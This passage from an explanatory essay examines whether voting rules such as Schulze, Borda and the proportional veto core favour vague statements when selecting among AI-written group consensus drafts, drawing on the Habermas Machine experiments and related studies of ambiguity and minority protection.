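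Finally, a language model acting as the judge may favour generic texts. Boehmer and colleagues observed that language models tend to rate short, generic statements more favourably, but they give no figures for the size of the effect. It probably varies from model to model, since the two judges that Low and colleagues compared differed greatly in how much they favoured specific statements. If a system trains its generator on such a judge's ratings, or uses the judge to predict people's rankings, vague drafts gain an advantage under Schulze, ranked pairs and Borda alike.

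Boehmer and colleagues corrected for this by rating each statement from 1 to 6 on how much a person would agree with it and, separately, on how much of the detail in her own opinion it included. They subtracted up to one point from the agreement score for missing detail. A generic statement that scores 6 for agreement but includes none of the detail ends up with 5, so it loses to a fully detailed statement that scores 5.5 for agreement.

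## What did the Habermas Machine select with the Schulze rule?

The Habermas Machine is the best-known system that uses a Condorcet-consistent rule to choose among a generator's drafts. Google DeepMind built it and named it after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who wrote about how people reach agreement through rational debate. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people in the UK.

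### From five opinions to one statement

The members of a group, usually five people, never talk to each other. They answer a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and the whole procedure takes about 15 minutes.

1. Each member privately writes an opinion, which averages 65 words.
2. The generator, a version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model, reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
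3. A smaller model reads each member's opinion and predicts how she would rank the 16 candidates.
4. The Schulze rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has four winners. The members rate and rank these themselves, and the Schulze rule picks the group's initial statement.
6. The members write critiques of that statement. The generator uses them to write revised candidates, which go through the same two elections.
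7. The members choose between the initial statement and the revised one.

The smaller model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, scores each candidate statement for each member. If two statements score a and b for a member, the probability that she prefers the first is eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ), so a lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance.

The members' own ballots cover only four of the 64 drafts in each round. If the model wrongly predicts that members would dislike a definite draft, they never see it. If its predictions were perfect and members judged drafts only by position, the winner would be whichever of the 64 drafts was closest to the median. In the earlier calculation with charges from £0 to £10, that draft would be about 8p from the median on average, compared with 29p for the best of 16.

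### Why the Schulze rule?

Tessler and colleagues wanted a rule that is independent of clones, so that very similar drafts would not split the vote. Generating 16 drafts from the same five opinions is likely to produce near-duplicates, and they acknowledge in their 2026 paper that they did nothing to make the drafts diverse beyond excluding exact copies. *habermas machine*, an online explainer that draws on the article's supplement, gives resistance to strategic voting as a second reason. Such resistance matters more in the members' own vote than in the simulated one, where a member can influence the result only by misrepresenting her opinion.

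Neither reason concerns finding the median, and ranked pairs would also have protected against clones. The 2026 paper also explains that the team prefers rankings to the averages of predicted agreement that Bakker and colleagues had used, because averaging assumes that one person's strength of feeling can be compared with another's.

According to *habermas machine*, every election, real or simulated, used the Schulze rule. The experiments compared versions of the system with and without the simulated election, and the election did the most to raise people's endorsement of the statements. Selecting drafts by predicted preference therefore helps, but we can't tell whether Borda would have selected blander drafts.

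### The contest with human mediators

In each of 75 groups of six, Tessler and colleagues picked one member at random to be the mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a generous bonus for each of their statements that the group liked best. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine. They preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time, agreed with it more strongly and rated its quality higher.

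This comparison with human mediators wouldn't show whether the machine's statements were bland. Members ranked the statements by how much they agreed with them, so a statement that nobody minded could win, and the mediators had the same reason to write one. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, and members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. But the extra length doesn't rule out blandness, because the added words could be qualifications.

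Another 155 people who hadn't taken part in the discussions rated the statements. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. Informativeness is the measure most likely to detect blandness, since an empty statement should score badly on it. However, the machine was compared only with amateurs, and a statement can be informative about the arguments on both sides without committing the group to anything.

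The raters saw less of the writer's own opinion in the machine's statements, but there was no reliable difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority's view or were polarising. So Tessler and colleagues are only partly right to summarise these ratings as showing greater perceived fairness.

The critiques also made a difference. In the three main cohorts, with 1,692 people in total, members preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. This might have been because the revision came later and they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran a further test with 245 people. After writing critiques, participants ranked statements from two versions of the machine, and they preferred those from the version that had been given the critiques. But we can't tell from these preferences whether revisions won by committing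 to more or to less.

### Did the statements change people's minds?

Before and after the session, members rated how much they agreed with a fixed proposition on each question. Tessler and colleagues measured group agreement as the percentage on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a 4 to 1 split scores 60 and a 3 to 2 split scores 20. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average, equivalent to one member changing sides in one of every five groups. In the first cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

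In 75 other groups, members read each other's opinions instead of group statements, and agreement didn't rise. When the human mediators' statements beat the machine's, they had a similar effect, so the convergence may come from mediation in general.

A vague statement can win endorsement because it is easy to agree with, but its vagueness doesn't make the fixed proposition easier to agree with. Blandness is therefore less likely to inflate this measure than to inflate endorsement. The propositions are still broad, so five people can all come to believe that taxes are too high without agreeing on any particular tax cut.

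In two-thirds of rounds, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. They probably wouldn't have said this about a text that expressed nobody's view, although some may have preferred the statement only because it was fuller or better written.

The team repeated the experiment with a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, and opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent. Opinion on rejoining the European Union didn't change.

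### How much weight did minorities get?

Tessler and colleagues used a model that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They drew a line from a text like "No, we should not raise taxes" to one like "Yes, we should raise taxes", and scored every opinion and group statement by its place along the line. The opinions' scores correlated at 0.64 with their writers' own ratings, and 96 per cent of group statements scored within the range of the group members' opinions.

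The researchers then treated each group statement's score as a weighted average:

statement's score = w × minority's score + (1 − w) × majority's score

Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. The estimated weight w was 0.29 for the initial statements and 0.36 for the revised ones.

We would expect a lower weight from Black's theorem. Suppose four members score +1 and the fifth scores −1. The median is +1, so the minority's weight, w, would be 0. If w equals the minority's share of the group, 0.2, the statement scores 0.6, which is the mean. The winners therefore seem to have been closer to averages than to medians. This could be because the generator wrote every draft from the whole group's opinions, so the Schulze rule had no draft at the median to select. Members may also prefer a draft that acknowledges the other side, rather than judging by position alone.

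A vague statement can also look like a compromise on this measure. "Manage traffic fairly" would probably fall between "Yes, we should charge cars" and "No, we should not charge cars", and so might "Charge cars £5 and exempt carers". The rise from 0.29 to 0.36 could mean that revisions gave minorities something they wanted, or that they toned down what majorities wanted. Both figures are averages over many groups, so they can't resolve the objection by Chooi and colleagues that the Schulze rule can override the minority in any particular group.

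### What the winning statements were like

*habermas machine* summarises a session on compulsory voting from the supplement. The four initial candidate statements came from different versions of the system, and the group chose the one from the full version. That statement acknowledged that compulsory voting might have benefits but was mainly against it. It also proposed that the government invest in ways to raise turnout without coercion, which no member had suggested.

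This statement takes a side, and anyone who wants to fine non-voters has to reject it. Its proposal is much less definite, because it leaves open what the government should invest in. On the five-point scale that Low and colleagues use, it would probably score 2, the score for a direction without specifics.

The revised candidates changed only minor details, so the critiques had little effect on how specific the text was. A version of the system without the simulated election produced the winner in this round. By the end, four of the five members opposed fines and the fifth still disagreed.

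*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) quotes a statement from the citizens' assembly. It opens with "Yes, we should be trying to reduce the number of people in prison" and calls for more emphasis on community-based punishment. Like the earlier system's statement on speed limits, it answers the question clearly but gives few details. This may be partly because the questions all call for a yes or a no.

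### A direct test of vagueness

Dong and colleagues measured the ambiguity of each of the assembly's winning statements by how much readers would disagree about what it permits. Each reader judges whether the statement permits a case and whether it prohibits it. If x is the average judgement, from 0 to 1, that the case is permitted, the ambiguity score for that case is 4x(1 − x). The statement's overall score is the average over all cases.

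Suppose the case is a £7 charge. Everyone would say that "Charge cars £5" rules it out, so x is 0 and the score is 0. If readers of "Manage traffic fairly" split evenly on whether it allows the charge, x is 0.5 and the score is 1. If nine out of ten say it does, x is 0.9 and the score is 0.36.

Ambiguity in this sense is close to a lack of commitment, but it isn't the same. Although "Do something about traffic" rules out no charge, it would score 0 for ambiguity in all such cases if every reader agreed that it allows any charge.

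Dong and colleagues expected ambiguity to help people agree by postponing their disputes. In groups that started with at least one supporter and one opponent of the proposition, more ambiguous statements got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more "slightly agree" and neutral ones. The disagree ratings changed little. Ambiguity seems to have made supporters less enthusiastic without winning over opponents.

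Ambiguity also showed no general advantage on Polis, a platform where people vote on each other's short comments. In four public consultations, one about Uber in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria, more ambiguous proposals didn't reliably get more support from both main opinion groups.

If the same pattern holds among the drafts for a single group, a vague draft would tend to lose under any rule that uses members' rankings. But the analysis compared winners from different groups, and a deeply divided group may get both a vaguer statement and lower ratings. A better test would compare each winner with the drafts it beat.

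Language models also simulated the readers. Their ambiguity scores for 20 university speech policies had only a moderate rank correlation (0.48) with those of real readers, and Dong and colleagues didn't compare the simulated readers with real readers of the assembly's statements. The scores are also relative, so they don't show whether the winners as a whole were vague.

The public data doesn't include a usable record of which statements won, so Dong and colleagues treated the statement with the best average rank in each election as the winner. With complete rankings, that is the Borda winner, which may sometimes differ from the statement the Schulze rule selected.

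A rubric could measure commitment more directly. The one in *Agora* scores statements separately for specificity, justification and acknowledgement of other perspectives. On specificity, the scores from Anthropic's language model Claude closely matched those of human coders, with a kappa of 0.90 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

### Is agreement the right goal?

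In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) objects that the Habermas Machine treats agreement as necessary. A session can't end with the finding that the members' positions are irreconcilable. Members write twice and vote twice, but never have to defend a view to each other. Palomo Hernández adds that the designers misread Habermas, who thought discussion requires openness to agreement but did not make agreement its goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) attributes a similar argument to another critic, Volpe.

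The objection is right about the voting. The Schulze rule always produces a winner, even if the members dislike every candidate, and they can't vote to send nothing. But Tessler and colleagues argued in 2024 that a group statement needn't express a single view, and that people may endorse one because it fairly describes a settled disagreement. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues gave "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y" as one form that common ground can take. Such a statement commits the group to nothing on Y, but unlike "Manage traffic fairly", it doesn't hide the dispute.

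Palomo Hernández also calls the system's standard of fairness utilitarian, meaning that it maximises the group's total satisfaction. That description fits the earlier system by Bakker and colleagues better, because the Habermas Machine uses only rankings.

Connor (2026), a linguistic anthropologist, makes the criticism closest to the charge of blandness. In *Computing consensus*, she warns that deliberation with language models creates "illusions of consensus" through "widely acceptable, generic statements". She studied interviews, lectures and press coverage about Polis, and mentions the Habermas Machine only as a similar system. Her argument is a reason to look for generic statements, but it does not measure how common they are.

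### Newer models and larger groups

DeepMind's team collected its data in 2023 with models that are now several generations old. It also tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, then a much newer and larger model, which predicted members' rankings less accurately than the small model. The team attributes this to the fact that only the small model had trained on participants' rankings. We can infer little from this comparison about the models of late 2026. A current generator might write more specific drafts or lean more strongly towards one position, and either would change the drafts the Schulze rule chooses from.

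Other researchers have reused the data and adapted the design. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) turns participants' opinions on 301 policy questions into 6,020 variants of the generator's prompt to study how robust machine-written statements are. It doesn't use the members' votes, so it doesn't test the voting rule. Low and colleagues built Habermolt around software agents because they see people's limited attention as the remaining obstacle to larger discussions.

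The Habermas Machine experiments used groups of up to five people. Tessler and colleagues consider its statements informative at that size but worry that statements for much larger groups could be bland. For 1,000 residents, they suggest finding a statement for each of 100 tables of ten, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for all ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which would make it easier to see where a detail disappeared.

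However, each level can drop more details, and using a majoritarian rule three times can give a minority control. If six out of ten are enough to prevail at every level, as few as 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 of the 1,000 residents could decide the final statement.

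## Which rules find common ground among machine-written statements?

Chooi and colleagues think the Schulze rule is a poor tool for finding common ground because it can override minorities. They want to guarantee that minorities are protected in every vote, not just on average, so they use the proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. According to *k-Approval Veto* (2025), researchers have also applied the core to siting wind farms and disposing of nuclear fuel.

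### What a coalition can block

A coalition of voters can block a statement if all its members prefer enough of the other statements to it. Smaller coalitions need more such statements. A coalition with 30 per cent of the voters must prefer more than 70 per cent of the list, which means eight statements on a list of ten. These voters can therefore block the two statements they like least, if they agree on which two those are. The core contains every statement that no coalition can block.

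The five residents who split 3 to 2 over a £10 charge ranked three statements. Three residents put the £10 charge first, "Manage traffic fairly" second and "no charge" last. The other two put "Manage traffic fairly" first, "no charge" second and the £10 charge last. These two are 40 per cent of the group, so they can block the £10 charge if they prefer more than 60 per cent of the list to it. They can, because they prefer two of the three statements, or 67 per cent. All five together can block the "no charge" option, because they all prefer "Manage traffic fairly" to it. No group can block "Manage traffic fairly", so it is the only statement in the core.

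Protecting the minority therefore means this group loses the definite statement that the Schulze rule would have elected. This doesn't happen in the first traffic vote, where the core contains only the £5 charge, the Condorcet winner.

The core can also exclude the median without any loss of precision. Suppose the committee whose members want £1, £2, £3, £9 and £10 chooses among eleven statements, one for each whole-pound charge from £0 to £10. Each member ranks the statements by how close they are to the charge they want. The Condorcet winner is £3, but the members who want £9 and £10 can block it because they both prefer the seven charges from £4 to £10, which make up 64 per cent of the list. The other three members can block £6 because they all prefer the five charges from £1 to £5. Only £4 and £5 are in the core. A rule that elects from the core would give this committee the compromise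 between its two camps that people often wrongly expect from a Condorcet rule.

Most rules sometimes elect a statement outside the core, so Chooi and colleagues measure how far outside it a winner lies. For each coalition, they add its share of the voters to the share of the list that all its members prefer to the winner, and subtract 1. The winner's critical epsilon is the largest result for any coalition, or zero if no result is positive. Among the five residents, the £10 charge has a critical epsilon of 2/5 + 2/3 − 1, or about 0.07. The value is 0.33 for no charge and zero for the vague statement.

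A smaller critical epsilon means better common ground. One sentence in the article states the opposite, but the definition and the results clearly show that sentence is wrong.

### Vote by veto

Moulin proved that a finite list always has at least one statement in the core. Vote by veto is a way to find one. Chooi and colleagues use this version:

1. The generator writes a list of statements.
2. The system picks a voter at random and asks which remaining statement she likes least.
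3. It removes that statement.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until one statement is left.

Reducing a list of m statements to one takes m − 1 vetoes. Suppose a coalition that cast t of them objects to the survivor. Each time a member cast a veto, she could have removed the survivor but removed a statement she liked even less. So the coalition's members can't all prefer any of the t statements they removed to the survivor. Excluding those and the survivor itself leaves at most m − t − 1 statements that they could all prefer, which is too few to block the survivor.

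This argument covers only the voters who cast the vetoes, and a small random draw may not represent the whole group. With three statements there are two vetoes, and there is a 36 per cent chance that both go to residents who want the £10 charge. Those residents then veto the no-charge statement and the vague one, so the £10 charge wins even though it is outside the full group's core.

Longer lists make this less likely, but to be 95 per cent sure of a winner with a critical epsilon of at most 0.1, the formula in the proof requires about 10,800 statements. Around 30 are enough to be 95 per cent sure that the list contains such a statement, so most of the 10,800 are needed to identify it.

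The experiment used a related method called veto by consumption, which doesn't depend on the order of voters. Micha and Kizilkaya (2026) describe it in *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings*. Every statement starts with a capacity equal to the number of voters. All voters use up the capacity of their least favourite statement at the same speed, and when it runs out they move on to their least favourite of the remaining statements. The last statement to run out wins. With the five residents, the no-charge statement runs out first and the £10 charge statement second, so the vague statement wins.

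### The rules compared

Chooi and colleagues tested five rules on six American political topics, three of them highly polarising and three less so. For each topic, the language model GPT-5 mini played 100 people with different backgrounds and beliefs. It wrote one statement from each person's point of view and ranked all 100 statements for each person. The researchers gave the voting rules only 20 random voters' rankings of 20 random statements, then calculated each winner's critical epsilon for all 100 voters and statements. They drew four samples in each of ten repetitions.

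| Rule | Abortion | Healthcare | Average of six topics | Abortion winners below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | 95% |
| Borda | 0.0075 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 | 88% |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0030 | 0.0047 | 75% |
| Instant runoff | 0.0203 | 0.0063 | 0.0128 | 65% |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0158 | 0.0337 | 45% |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0082 | 0.0180 | 58% |

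The five rules finished in the same order on all six topics. Veto by consumption came first, as expected, since it always elects from the core of the sample it is given. Plurality did worse than a random choice on every topic, presumably because it doesn't count how many people dislike the winner.

Borda's average is little more than half of Schulze's, but both are small. On abortion, Schulze's score of 0.0108 means that ignoring about 1 per cent of the voters would typically have prevented a block. The Schulze rule can override minorities, as its critics complain, but it seldom did so to a large extent here. Some individual results were far worse. On abortion, the 99th percentile was 0.143 under both rules, so Borda does not protect against the worst cases.

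The scores may be low partly because the prompt always asked for a "bridging statement". A list with more partisan drafts would give a majoritarian rule more chances to override somebody.

The simulated voters are another weakness. When GPT-5 mini had to rank all 100 statements at once, it often produced nearly the same ranking for very different people. The researchers therefore had it repeatedly pick the ten best and ten worst of the remaining statements until all were ranked. Even then, its rankings at two reasoning-effort settings correlated at only 0.80. The test may also partly measure how well a model agrees with itself. A GPT model that chose from the same 20 statements without seeing any ballots averaged 0.007, not far behind the Schulze rule.

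However, the order was the same when Chooi and colleagues applied the rules to real rankings from the Habermas Machine experiments, the Eurovision Song Contest, Polish local elections and elections collected by Britain's Electoral Reform Society. Among the standard rules, Borda again had the lowest critical epsilon and plurality the highest. They didn't test ranked pairs. They suggest Borda as a practical compromise because it is easy to calculate and explain. They also suggest using it to choose within the core when several statements have a score of zero.

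### When a model writes the winner

A system could also skip the vote and ask a model to write a common-ground statement. Chooi and colleagues tried this with different amounts of information, first for mixed electorates and then for all-progressive or all-conservative groups. The table gives the average critical epsilon over the six topics.

| What the model received | Mixed voters | Progressives | Conservatives |
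|---|---|---|---|
| The topic only | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.073 |
| 20 statements | 0.013 | 0.012 | 0.061 |
| 20 statements and 20 voters' rankings | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.049 |
| Descriptions of 20 voters | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.022 |
| (Veto by consumption, for comparison) | 0.0005 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |

For mixed groups, a model that knew the voters' rankings or backgrounds did about as well as the Schulze rule. It did about the same for progressives but much worse for conservatives. Much of this difference comes from the model's lean on abortion, which showed when it wrote without any information about the voters. Describing the voters to the model reduced the problem, but conservatives could still block its statements on abortion, which had an average critical epsilon of 0.107, compared with 0.001 under veto by consumption.

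### Ninety-nine neutral drafts and one insult

Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze rule partly for its independence of clones. Chooi and colleagues argue that this is the wrong property for machine-written lists. They imagine a model that writes 100 statements, of which 99 are neutral and one insults a minority. Voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable, and a slight majority prefers the insult. Since copies don't affect the result, the choice is in effect between one neutral statement and the insult, and the insult wins.

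The core gives the opposite result. If 49 of 100 voters object to the insult, they can block it, because they prefer 99 per cent of the list to it and blocking requires only a little over 51 per cent. Even two voters could block it. The reasoning is that a statement the model hardly ever writes is probably a fringe view, so a few people should be able to block it.

Their other objection is that the protection is brittle. They cite an election in which near-clones changed the Schulze result.

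But how often a model writes a statement is a poor measure of the statement's merit if the model is biased towards certain kinds of statement. Suppose it writes 99 versions of "Manage traffic fairly" and one "Charge cars £5", and 95 of 100 residents prefer the £5 charge to all the rest. The Schulze rule would elect the charge. Under the core, however, the other five residents can block it, because they prefer 99 per cent of the list to it and need only 95 per cent. The core can thus give a very small minority a veto over anything definite when the model usually writes vague statements.

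Chooi and colleagues accept that the mix of statements must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest using a politically moderate model, training one for the purpose, or writing each statement from a random voter's point of view, as they did in their experiment. These suggestions address political balance, but a politically balanced generator can still produce vague statements.

### Building fairness into the writing

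Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, object that a vote on finished drafts comes too late, because the model has already decided what the group can choose from. They apply fairness to each step of the writing. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives each possible next token a probability. Blair and Larson represent each member by a model that has read her opinion. The more likely her model would have been to write a text, the better that text is assumed to suit her. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a series of choices in which each depends only on the current state, here the text so far.)

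The fairness guarantee applies to a lottery over complete statements, with probabilities chosen to maximise the product of the members' expected scores. Suppose six of nine residents value only a £10 charge and three value only no charge. If the lottery picks the £10 charge with probability p, the product is p⁶(1 − p)³, which is largest when p is 2/3. Each camp then gets its preferred outcome with a probability equal to its share of the group. No coalition could do better by using its share of the probability to design its own lottery. But this fairness holds only before the draw, and afterwards the three residents may be left with a £10 charge and nothing in return.

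The exact calculation also requires a list of every possible text. Blair and Larson tested it on artificial texts of four tokens, with three options for each token, for a total of 81 texts.

Blair and Larson have no guarantee for a single statement, and instead search for the text that best suits the least satisfied member. They note that a search which takes the most agreeable token at each step may choose "less informative tokens that avoid commitment". For example, a resident who opposes charges might dislike a sentence that begins "Charge", even if she would accept "Charge only heavy lorries". A method that looks several tokens ahead can find the longer phrase. Blair and Larson didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, vagueness can enter a text while the model is writing it, before any voting rule is applied.

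The researchers compared methods on questions from the Habermas Machine data. Their main measure was the text's perplexity under the least satisfied member's model, which is lower when the text is more predictable to that model. In a second test, GPT-4.1 ranked texts from six methods on each member's behalf, and the researchers recorded each method's worst rank.

| Method | Perplexity, main test | Worst rank, second test |
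|---|---|---|
| Beam search, which keeps the four best partial texts | 2.87 | 5.07 |
| Looking a few tokens ahead | 4.18 | 5.80 |
| Best of 4 complete drafts (5 in the second test) | 6.35 | 5.33 |
| Best of 50 complete drafts | not tested | 3.33 |
| Habermas Machine procedure with a prompted model | 9.67 | 5.40 |
| Original Habermas Machine statement | 15.69 | not tested |

The main test favours the two search methods, because they optimise the quantity it measures. When GPT-4.1 judged the results, both did worse than writing 50 drafts and keeping the best one. The comparison with the original Habermas Machine is weaker still, because a different model wrote its statements and two of the three repeat one member's opinion almost word for word.

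### A good score can hide a vague text

Some of the texts that Blair and Larson print suggest that statements with better scores can make weaker commitments. On whether it is acceptable to use animals for food, the prompted Habermas Machine's text called for a ban on inhumane farming practices. The beam-search text recommended treating animals with "respect and care" and considering how food choices affect animal welfare and the environment, but proposed no ban. In a test with 41 participants from Bowling Green, Kentucky, beam search had the best perplexity, 3.29, with a text about general problems such as housing, transport and mental health. The prompted Habermas Machine had the worst, 14.08, with a text that named traffic cameras, parking rules and tenants' rights.

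Perplexity may itself encourage this, because stock phrases are easy to predict whatever opinion a model is given. But these are only a few texts, and one is a counterexample. On whether we live in a golden age of democracy, beam search produced a plain no, while most of the other methods produced hedged answers.

Critical epsilon depends only on rankings, so it neither directly rewards stock phrases nor detects them. "Manage traffic fairly" has a score of zero among the five residents, and a detailed plan ranked the same way would have the same score. If voters tend to put vague statements in the middle of their rankings, a rule could do very well on this measure by electing them. The low scores of Borda and veto by consumption therefore don't show whether their winning statements were specific.

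*Agora* gives an example of statements with similar support but different quality. In its experiment, 44 students revised policy proposals to win over 90 people, whose support a model predicted from interviews. One group of students could listen to those people's reasons, while the other saw only the level of support. Both groups reached about 70 to 75 per cent predicted support, but the second group's statements scored lower for quality (0.35 out of 1, against 0.46), a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. One student in that group described adding "more and more words that kind of mask the meaning". However, the groups scored almost equally for specificity, and the quality gap came mainly from how often statements acknowledged opposing views.

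### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how specific the Schulze, ranked pairs and Borda winners are on the same ballots. Chooi and colleagues have applied several rules to the Habermas Machine's ballots, and Dong and colleagues have scored the ambiguity of its statements, so a comparison could build on their work. But participants ranked only four statements at a time, and Schulze's simulations suggest that with so few options, his rule and ranked pairs would choose different winners in only about 15 of every 1,000 elections.

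A better test would have people rank 16 or more drafts that vary separately in position and detail. Researchers would find the winner under each rule, and other people, unaware of which drafts had won, would judge what each draft permits in concrete cases. This needn't take many cases or raters. When Dong and colleagues scored 20 university speech policies with simulated raters, ten cases and ten raters gave nearly the same order as 20 cases and 30 raters, with an average correlation of 0.87. Asking a language model how vague each draft seems would be easier but unreliable. On a set of policies that Dong and colleagues designed to mislead, such ratings nearly reversed the correct order.

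A study would need to compare the winning statements with the losing drafts as well as with each other. If the winners were vaguer than the losers under every rule, including Borda and a veto rule, the most likely cause would be the voters' own preferences.

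## Is a bland result a fault, and how can a compromise be kept specific?

If a group's members prefer a vague statement, a rule that elects it correctly reflects their rankings. Whether the result is a fault depends on what the group wanted the statement for. A residents' association that only wants to show the council that its members agree might be content with "Manage traffic fairly", but an association that hopes to influence the charge gains nothing by sending it.

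### The case for agreeing on less

Foley and Maskin support Condorcet voting partly because of a "compromise principle", the view that a happy medium in politics is better than either of two warring extremes. They argue that, among reasonable voting rules, only Condorcet voting (when there is a Condorcet winner) and the Borda count always satisfy it. Because the principle concerns an option's position between the extremes, it favours the £5 charge over both the £10 charge and no charge in the first traffic vote, but it is no reason to prefer "Manage traffic fairly" to the £5 charge.

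The American philosopher John Rawls defended another kind of agreement, the overlapping consensus, in *Political Liberalism* (1993). Citizens with different religions and moral philosophies can accept the same principles of justice for reasons drawn from their own beliefs. A Catholic and an atheist might both support religious freedom without agreeing why it matters, and the principle they share can still be quite definite. In the same way, one resident might support a £5 charge because it cleans the air and another because it pays for buses. The group can leave both reasons out of its statement and still commit to the charge just as firmly.

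The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that people who disagree deeply can live and act together by leaving some disagreements unresolved. Judges can agree on who should win a case without sharing a theory of the law, and people can agree on an abstract principle, such as freedom of speech, while disagreeing about what it requires in particular cases. This supports vague wording, because it leaves details to later decision-makers, who may know more than the drafters. The argument is strongest when the group will have a say in those later decisions.

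### Who decides what the text leaves out?

If the residents send "Manage traffic fairly", those who disagree about the charge will have to take their dispute to the council, where they no longer have equal votes and the best-connected may win. The council could also introduce a £10 charge and cite the statement as evidence that all nine residents support it, although four of them wanted no charge.

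Diplomats call deliberate vagueness "constructive ambiguity". A well-known example is the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, which largely ended three decades of violence in Northern Ireland. The negotiators could not agree on whether the Irish Republican Army (IRA) had to disarm before Sinn Féin, the party linked to it, could join the government. The parties instead committed "to use any influence they may have" to achieve paramilitary disarmament within two years, and did not specify what would happen if they failed. That May, 71 per cent of voters in Northern Ireland approved the agreement.

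The parties then disputed what the text meant. The Ulster Unionists refused to share power until the IRA began to disarm, and Sinn Féin replied that the agreement set no such condition. The new government took office only in December 1999, and Britain suspended it ten weeks later because disarmament had not begun. The IRA finished disarming in 2005, five years after the target date. Power-sharing returned in 2007, after another suspension of more than four years.

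Even so, the ambiguity was probably worthwhile, since a clear answer in 1998 might have driven one side out of the talks. But the agreement was detailed on many other points, including the size of the new assembly and a timetable for releasing prisoners, and an independent commission oversaw disarmament. "Manage traffic fairly" comes with no detailed clauses and no body to settle what it leaves open.

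A group that wants a more definite statement can change the voting rule, the list of candidates, or both. It can change the rule by having voters grade statements instead of ranking them. It can change the list by adding "no statement" as an option on the ballot, or by requiring a minimum level of detail. Holding separate votes on position and detail changes both, and so does publishing several statements instead of one.

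### Letting silence compete

A group can add "Send no statement" to the list. A vague text then can't be the Condorcet winner if a majority would rather send nothing. The Habermas Machine doesn't offer this option.

Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, counts its members' rankings with a version of the Schulze rule. In April 2021 it voted on how to respond when Richard Stallman, the founder of the Free Software Foundation, rejoined the foundation's board. The ballot published by Debian (2021) had eight options, from calling for the removal of the whole board to supporting Stallman's reinstatement. Roeckx (2021), the project's secretary, announced that the winning option was "Debian will not issue a public statement on this issue".

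Electorama's recount, *Debian 2021 General Resolution 001*, shows that issuing no statement beat each of the other seven options, so it was the Condorcet winner. It even beat a call for the foundation "to further its governance processes", which sounds like the mildest statement on the list. But the official tally shows that 178 members preferred calling for the whole board's removal to issuing no statement, out of the 420 who voted according to Slashdot's *Debian Votes to Issue No Statement on Stallman's Return*.

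Silence can defeat a definite compromise as easily as an empty one. Suppose each of the nine residents in the first traffic vote ranks her favourite statement first and silence second. Silence beats both the £10 charge and no charge by 5 to 4, and it beats the £5 charge by 8 to 1. Without that option, the residents would have asked for £5. Each camp blocks the other by ranking silence second, so the group says nothing, which is the least committal result.

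A group that says nothing also gives up its influence. In the mailing-list discussion of Debian's *General Resolution* (2021), one contributor argued that public statements are one way the project can remove obstacles to free software, and cited its earlier statements on patents.

The name of the option matters too. Debian's ballots also included a default option called "Further Discussion". A later proposal, Debian's *General Resolution* on changing how it votes, warned that this name implies more than rejecting the other options. Members might therefore hesitate to rank it above statements they opposed. "Send no statement" would be a plainer name.

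### Requiring a minimum of detail

The rubric in *Agora* scores specificity from 0 to 3. A statement that anyone could agree with scores 0, and one that gives only a direction scores 1. A statement with at least one concrete element, such as a number or a condition, scores 2. To score 3, it needs several such elements and must explain how the policy would be carried out, for example who pays, who enforces it or when it starts. "Manage traffic fairly" would score 0, "Charge cars" 1 and "Charge cars £5" 2. If a group admitted only statements that scored at least 2, it could use any voting rule to choose among them.

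The group should set this minimum on specificity alone, because *Agora*'s overall quality score can hide a lack of it. The formula is

Q = V × (S/3 + J/2 + P)/3

where V is 1 for a genuine policy statement and 0 otherwise, S is specificity, J is justification (0 to 2) and P is 1 if the statement acknowledges other perspectives. "Charge cars £5" gives no reason and mentions no other view, so it scores only 0.22. Now take "Manage traffic fairly, because shops, drivers and residents all need the town centre and their needs conflict". If an assessor gives it full marks for its reason and for acknowledging other views, it scores 0.67 with no policy content at all. The overall score also penalises the kind of agreement that Rawls defended, in which people support the same policy and leave their reasons out.

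*Agora*'s experiment illustrates the problem but doesn't test this remedy. The researchers applied the rubric only afterwards and paid a $50 bonus to the students whose proposals had the highest predicted support. Specificity averaged 1.68 out of 3 among students who could hear people's reasons and 1.57 among those who couldn't. One student in the first group concluded that "the less you say, it seems better". The researchers suggest showing future users a quality score next to the support score.

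A minimum also has drawbacks. A generator could meet it by inserting a number that no member asked for, and members might accept the number without much thought. The minimum would also stop a group from sending a principle when its members agree on nothing more specific.

### Voting on detail separately

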